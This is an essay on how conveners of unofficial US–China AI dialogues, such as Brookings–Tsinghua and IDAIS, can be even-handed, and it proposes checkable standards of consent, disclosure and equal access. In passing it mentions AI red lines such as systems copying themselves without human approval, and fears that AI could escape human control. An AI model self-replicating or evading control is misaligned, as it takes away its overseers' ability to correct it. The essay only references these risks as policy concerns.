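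The mediator asked Sheila what had been going on and helped her along with questions. She then invited Doreen to respond and tell them what happened "as she sees it". She sympathised with Sheila about the stress, but when Doreen described her own, with five children and three grandchildren, the mediator told her not to repeat herself. Doreen eventually asked why only Sheila's stress mattered. The mediator was an experienced professional who said nobody had accused her of taking sides before. She denied it, began to argue, and ended the hearing.

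This is only one hearing, and Garcia and colleagues set out to explain Doreen's impression, not to decide whether the mediator was biased. But they think the mediator may have misjudged which of the two needed support. A mediator between states could make the same mistake, because a state with one kind of power may lack another. A government that is ahead in AI, for example, can still send the less prepared delegation.

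Their main advice is to tell both parties about any extra help and ask each what it needs. A party who knows why the other is getting more attention may accept it, or may point out a need that the mediator has missed. They admit that discussing a party's weaknesses in front of an opponent may not be feasible or desirable, and a government's delegates would surely find it humiliating. A convener could avoid this by offering everyone the same help, without calling any party weak. A delegation that already has enough lawyers will decline the offer of another.

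### Equal rules or an equal ability to take part

Zamir (2013), in *The Myth of Mediator Neutrality*, wants to replace neutrality with "equal partiality" because she thinks the usual ideal makes mediation less likely to empower disadvantaged groups. Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*, likewise suggests that a neutrality standard may worsen existing inequalities. Their proposals give the mediator more discretion, and Doreen's hearing shows how that can go wrong. Equal rules, such as equal time limits, are easier for both parties to check.

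Parties agree to equal rules so that each can be heard, and the rules fail if one side cannot use them. Even-handedness should therefore mean that both sides can take part. Each must be able to understand what is being negotiated, give its own account before answering the other's, raise its main concern and get competent advice. Equal rules are the sensible starting point, and a facilitator who departs from them should do so openly and offer the same help to both sides.

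A facilitator can meet this standard without making the parties equally powerful. Few facilitators could do that, and one who tried would be working for a different outcome, which the stronger side could reasonably call bias. So Norway was not at fault merely because Israel got the better deal. It failed to meet the standard when it rebuked only the Palestinians for rewriting a draft. It failed again when it advised the Israelis during the final telephone calls, while Arafat, who was not working in his own language, had colleagues but no international advisers with him.

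## Which standard a convener of AI talks between rival states must meet

Unofficial meetings between Americans and Chinese on artificial intelligence (AI) attempt less than the Oslo channel did, and no participant can sign an agreement for a government. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes a busy network of these Track II meetings, mostly run by think tanks and universities. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit, runs several. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, takes part in one on economics that includes AI. Samm Sacks, who specialises in Chinese technology, attended several on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026.

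One of the best-documented talks of this kind is a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began in October 2019. It had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its participants are well connected. Colin Kahl, a former under-secretary of defence, told a Brookings audience that he had led the American delegation for a couple of years (Brookings, 2025).

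The two governments also talk to each other about AI, but less smoothly. Their first official meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former US official, calls it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to try again. Their Washington summit in September ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said the two sides would set up a China-US AI Dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next official exchange was due in November.

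### What the meetings do and do not bargain over

David Edelman, an MIT researcher who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says Track II explores "not policies, but ideas", and that governments can deny any connection with the results. He thinks the two sides meet out of mutual interest, not trust. Sacks told NPR that people speak more candidly because they don't feel they need to reach a public consensus. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the talks to a road map of each side's views and likely reactions.

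Governments sometimes use Track II meetings to test ideas. China cut off military talks with the United States in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the senior China official on the National Security Council, says the Americans floated ideas in Track II about the level and topics of renewed talks, then negotiated them officially. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, credits years of Track II with the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* records that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached the same understanding earlier. The order of events fits Shanahan's claim, but the leaders might have agreed on this without help. Beran's account is more convincing because she used the channel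 from inside the government, although she is about to become president of the National Committee, which runs such talks.

The participants can discuss the hardest subjects but cannot bargain over them. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese body, the China-U.S. Green Fund, included semiconductors in the talks behind the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). No participant could offer an export licence for advanced chips in return for a promise about military AI.

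Some meetings do bargain over words. The digital economy dialogue was off the record but published a consensus text. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams were more cautious with their glossary of AI terms. For the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", they compared the definitions their governments' agencies had published and did not try to agree on one. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher, told China Daily that the point was also to understand "why we define things differently". A convener has more influence over a joint statement than over such a comparison, because somebody has to write the statement's first draft and decide which objections to accept.

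### Three ways a convener can lean

A convener may favour a country, a view of AI risk, or a funder or company, so checking only for national loyalty is not enough.

A convener's most obvious ties are national, and both sides have reason to worry about them. In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, defended official AI talks as a way to see where China was going and what its failures were. If the United States shut itself out, she asked, how could it understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it?" Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that she was speaking at an event of the Asia Society, an American organisation. The following month, the Asia Society co-hosted a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing that covered AI. Chu's opinions are not the society's, but a Chinese delegate who had read them might be careful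 about what he told an American host. The American guests had similar reason to be careful, since the Chinese co-host was the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, as Feng (2026) notes in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*.

Conveners disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. Some think advanced AI could escape human control and kill large numbers of people. Others worry more about cyberattacks or think excessive caution is the bigger danger. None of these views is specific to one country.

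Funding can create a third kind of bias. The Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, starting in 1957. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) reports that they seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered biased towards communism. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has named its funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. An AI company would be a more awkward funder because it could gain from rules that burden its rivals, including foreign ones.

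### A convener with a declared view

The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which had brought together senior scientists from China and the West five times by mid-2026. The forum says its mission is to "drive global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks" and to ensure that everyone shares the benefits. Guests therefore know before they arrive that the forum thinks the risks are real and that countries should act on them together.

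The forum is an American non-profit that began inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and became independent in late 2024. The two remain in close contact because their missions overlap, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. But scientists from both sides founded the dialogues: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio from Canada, and Stuart Russell from Berkeley. The 2025 Shanghai meeting had a Chinese partner, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

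Unlike Kelman's workshops, these meetings produce public demands. At the 2024 meeting in Venice, the scientists called for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. They also wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross agreed "red lines", such as copying themselves without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They said independent safety research should eventually receive a third as much funding as AI research and development. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels prints the recommendations in full and calls the scientists "disinterested". He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which owns the house where the scientists met and funds the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

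The 2026 London meeting produced another signed statement, which called on states to treat the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

At an IDAIS meeting, the scientists from both countries broadly share the convener's opinions. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, has likewise found that many experts on both sides have similar worries, whatever their political differences. These shared opinions give neither delegation an advantage, unlike those of the physicist who chairs the missile talks while agreeing with one delegation.

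It may still separate everyone in the room from officials who are not there. NPR reports that American officials have focused on cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, while Chinese officials think about keeping their regime stable and making their own hardware. Officials in either capital could conclude that their scientists had joined foreigners in pressing for restrictions. Pugwash had this problem. Some governments and groups thought it too friendly to communism, and others thought it too hostile. Guest and colleagues write that both avoided engaging with its ideas.

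The scientists also agree partly because of who was invited, much as participants in early Arab–Israeli meetings agreed partly because only dovish Israelis attended. People who think extreme AI risk is a fantasy are unlikely to attend a three-day meeting to draft a statement about it.

The gap between scientists and officials is easy to exaggerate, at least in China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders, including one about keeping the human ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American research institute that wants AI development to slow down, had reason to pick encouraging quotations, but the leaders did make these statements in public. They may accept that AI is dangerous and still reject a particular remedy.

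### How a call to slow down can look national

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted action against smuggling and against remote access to data centres outside China.

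NPR reported that the American companies' push for a global agreement to slow down "did not go over well in China". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Beijing accused Washington of using a Cold War playbook to hold back Chinese AI.

It is hard to tell which half of the essay offended Beijing. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) presents Guo's remarks as an answer to the demand for limits on China. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency, presents them as a reply to the call to slow down and does not mention chips. A convener who had supported only the slowdown might therefore have offended Beijing anyway.

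The design of a slowdown can also favour one country, even if it doesn't mention chips. If both countries stop where they are, the leader keeps its lead, but if both stop at the same level of capability, the leader has to wait while the other catches up. Timing also matters. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported by China Daily, the best Chinese models were about 15 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores early in 2026, but only about 3 per cent behind in October. A freeze in the spring would therefore have preserved a larger American lead than one in the autumn.

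A Chinese official can therefore see a call to slow down as an American proposal without doubting its backers' sincerity. Addressing the call to the US government can add to this impression. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about the danger of AI automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace, as the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports.

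Washington was hardly more receptive to Amodei. President Trump played down calls to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". A convener who shared Amodei's view on the pace of AI would have disagreed with both governments, but only China could also complain that the plan was directed against it.

Conveners would be wise to keep their view of the danger separate from their view of the remedy. Experts from both countries can agree that an AI system might help terrorists make a pathogen. A convener who goes on to recommend a freeze, a common ceiling or a limit on chips is proposing something that would burden each country differently, and should expect each side to work out how.

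### What each of the four positions would require

A convener with no stake and no view would have no loyalty to either country, no funding from anyone with an interest in AI, and no opinion about how dangerous AI is. A mediation institute from a country outside the rivalry might come close. But people who aren't worried about AI seldom raise money for meetings on its dangers, and if they did, choosing that topic would already favour one view of what matters.

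Choosing panel members who know nothing of the dispute, as Burton wanted, would be a particular handicap in AI talks. Guest and colleagues want facilitators to supply technical findings that some participants may not know and to notice when people are talking past each other. The second task is hard because some AI safety terms have different nuances in English and Chinese. A chair who did not know the field would depend on the delegations for both tasks.

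Guest and colleagues instead recommend that facilitators treat both sides even-handedly and be open about their own convictions. They also recommend being open about motives, since trust suffers if unexpected ones come to light later. They cite Peter Jones, who has long experience of running Track II talks and advises facilitators to be "impartial but not neutral" and to express any strong view they have. The Safe AI Forum could meet this standard, as could many universities and foundations. Fynn Heide, one of Guest's two co-authors, now runs the forum, so their advice suits the work he went on to do. The main danger is that the convener invites people who already agree with it, helps them write a statement that reflects its own views, and then presents this as a consensus between two rival countries.

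The insider-partial position fits AI talks less well, because hardly anybody is an insider in both Washington and Beijing. Brookings and the Tsinghua centre each know their own government, so together they can do some of what a Nicaraguan pastor did alone. The founders of IDAIS are close in a different way, as colleagues in one field of research. But insiders face pressure at home. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections than Americans on average, which may limit what they can say. They also warn that participants from either country may damage their careers by seeming to deal with an adversary. When two insiders convene a meeting together, there may be nobody to settle their disagreements.

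Kydd found that a side more readily believes a warning from a mediator who favours it. A convener with a known national loyalty could therefore credibly tell Washington that China would never accept a certain demand, or tell Beijing the same about the United States, but delegates can do this without the convener's help. Shanahan says Chinese participants are now telling him, for the first time, that AI is too important not to discuss even though China is behind in some areas. An American official may take this more seriously from him, a retired general, than from a Chinese professor or a peace group. If the convener passed on such messages instead, the other side would have to worry that whatever it said in private was going straight to its rival.

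Kydd's model also implies that governments may discount warnings from a convener whose main loyalty is to reducing AI risk, just as the parties in his model discount those from a mediator who only wants peace. Such a convener would do better to let each delegation choose its own technical experts and have them examine the evidence together.

### Neutral hosts

Meeting in a third country can reduce suspicion. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the American think tank that published the advice by Guest and colleagues, suggests Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both the United States and China, so that neither side has symbolic control. The institute also mentions flights, visas and comfortable rooms, which may matter as much to a professor deciding whether to come.

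A neutral location does not ensure that talks succeed. The official meeting in 2024 took place in Switzerland, and Hass blames its failure on poor preparation. Talks can also succeed in countries that are not neutral. Brookings says its dialogue with Tsinghua met in neutral countries, but it held the ninth meeting in Munich, and Germany is an American ally. IDAIS has met in Britain, Italy and China.

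Inviting people from countries other than the United States and China can make a meeting less balanced. Guest and colleagues generally favour inviting them, partly because the meeting may then feel less like a contest between two powers. But among the ten countries that produced the most AI research, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not a clear American ally. A meeting of the world's leading experts could therefore seem skewed against China even if everyone were invited on merit. Inviting more people from countries close to China might correct this, but the group would have somewhat less expertise.

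Host governments also have aims of their own. Singapore hosted a conference in 2025 where more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on priorities for AI safety research, as its organisers report in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes work on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Singapore has a view of AI risk and some prestige at stake, but neither gives it an obvious reason to prefer one superpower.

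The institute's other advice, which is sensible but largely untested, is for organisers to take money from foundations not strongly associated with a party or with a hawkish or dovish line, and to invite people with varied opinions of the other country. Guest and colleagues based this advice on the history of Pugwash and other scientific meetings, handbooks about violent conflicts, and their own judgement. They admit they had little experience of AI safety dialogues when they wrote it in 2023.

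They also make some suggestions that favour a particular agenda. They want facilitators to keep participants on AI safety, and suggest limiting discussion of military uses because it encourages people to think about rivalry. A narrow topic probably helps a short meeting, but Chinese participants may think American chip controls are the main obstacle to cooperation, and a rule to discuss only safety would keep this complaint out. The Oslo ground rule against dwelling on past grievances had a similar drawback for the Palestinians.

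### A standard that the delegations can check

Conveners cannot prove they have no private sympathies, so a useful standard should concern things the delegations can observe. The five requirements in the table are a proposal, not an established code. Existing guidance supports parts of them, but the specific tests are judgements based on what went wrong in earlier talks.

| Requirement | What the delegations could check | Basis |
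|---|---|---|
| Consent of both sides | A leading institution from each country accepts the convener, chair and topic before every round | The UN treats consent as critical. Asking for it again before each round is a new proposal. |
| Disclosure of views and money | Both sides receive the convener's policy positions, funders, conditions on funding, and ties to governments and AI companies before they accept | Guest and colleagues advise openness about motives, and American mediators must disclose conflicts of interest. Listing policy positions is a new proposal. |
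| Equal say over agenda and participants | Each side chooses its own delegation and can add a topic, and both can see which suggestions the convener rejected | A judgement based on the Oslo talks and on Arab–Israeli dialogues |
| Equal access to the convener | Both sides get the same offers of private meetings, the same drafts at the same time, and the same notice of briefings for officials | A judgement based on Norway's help for Israel in the last hours of the Oslo talks |
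| A rule for stepping aside | Both sides agree in advance on a replacement and on what would require the convener to hand over | The UN and American codes tell mediators when to withdraw. The replacement and the specific triggers are new proposals. |

Consent has to come from institutions with some standing, because a convener can always find a willing professor on each side. It need not come from the governments themselves, since requiring that would make the meetings official. But Kennedy says Track II needs some government support on both sides to work, and Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, says approval from top leaders matters in China. A convener should at least know whether the relevant officials object. Even then, consent would be only weak evidence that the convener was fair.

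A convener should disclose the policies it favours as well as its general mission. If delegates know only that it wants to reduce extreme AI risks, the Chinese side cannot tell whether it supports chip controls, and the American side cannot tell whether it wants a freeze. If it has campaigned for either, it should tell both sides before they read about it in a newspaper. It should also disclose the policies its funders favour. A company whose head was asking Washington to withhold chips from China could disclose this fully and still be a poor choice to pay for the meeting, because the Chinese side would have good reason to refuse.

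An equal say over participants should also stop the convener from choosing only people who share its views. If the American institution wants to bring someone who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated, the convener should not be able to veto that person for holding that view, though it can insist that everyone follow the ground rules. Guest and colleagues recommend choosing people who want to solve the problem under discussion, which is reasonable as long as participants don't have to accept the convener's account of the problem.

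Equal access matters most when the convener writes the first draft of a statement or briefs officials afterwards. A Chinese participant who sees the English draft only on the last morning has not had an equal chance to change it. The convener must also protect confidences. In a later brief, Guest and Zoe Williams warn that Track II talks may reveal how advanced a country's offensive AI capabilities are, which they call "unintended capabilities disclosure". Equal access should therefore give both sides the same opportunities to speak with the convener, but no right to learn what the other side said.

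The rule for when a convener must step aside is the hardest to design. One complaint should not be enough to remove a convener, but the rule offers little protection if only the convener can decide. One compromise would require the convener to hand over after concealing a significant tie or funder, or after campaigning during the talks for a measure aimed at one of the two countries. In other cases, the complaining side would explain its objection, hear the convener's answer, and could then ask for the replacement to take over from the next round. That side could still leave at any time, but it would not have to end the dialogue to remove the convener.

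This standard permits strong views about AI, so the Safe AI Forum's mission would not disqualify it, and its Chinese founders and partner are points in its favour. Its participants can judge better than outsiders whether it gives both sides an equal say over drafts and invitations. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue meets much of the standard because an institution from each country convenes it. Each institution has its own team and publishes its own reports, so the dialogue depends less on the fairness of a single organiser.

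### The case against the standard

These requirements could damage the informality that makes Track II useful. Brookings says its dialogue with Tsinghua was deliberately discreet, partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. A file of written consents and rejected topics might leak, or might make a retired official nervous about proposing anything his former ministry would dislike. Guest and colleagues recommend not revealing who said what, and sometimes keeping participants' names from the public.

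The requirements may also affect the two sides unequally. An American university can usually accept an invitation on its own authority, while a Chinese one may need to ask officials. Requiring the "consent of both sides" could then give Beijing a veto over the convener, the topic and the guests that Washington does not have. The right to add topics could also let other disputes displace a meeting's subject. A meeting on biological risks might spend its three days on chip controls and Taiwan, and participants might learn nothing about pathogens.

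Part of the answer is to require less in writing. The convener can disclose information to the two delegations and not to the press, and can explain aloud why it rejected a topic. Each side could have the right to add one topic, with a fixed amount of time. Beijing's greater control over Chinese institutions is harder to deal with, but it exists under any rules. A convener who ignored it would probably get a Chinese delegation that could not speak freely, or no Chinese delegation.

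Private disclosure reassures the people in the room, who tend to trust the convener already, but gives officials outside little basis for trust. How much to publish should therefore depend on what the meeting produces. Two teams comparing definitions of an autonomous weapon can keep most of their arrangements private. A convener whose guests publicly tell governments to restrict AI should publish its funders, its own policy positions and how it chose the guests, even if some of them then decline to attend.
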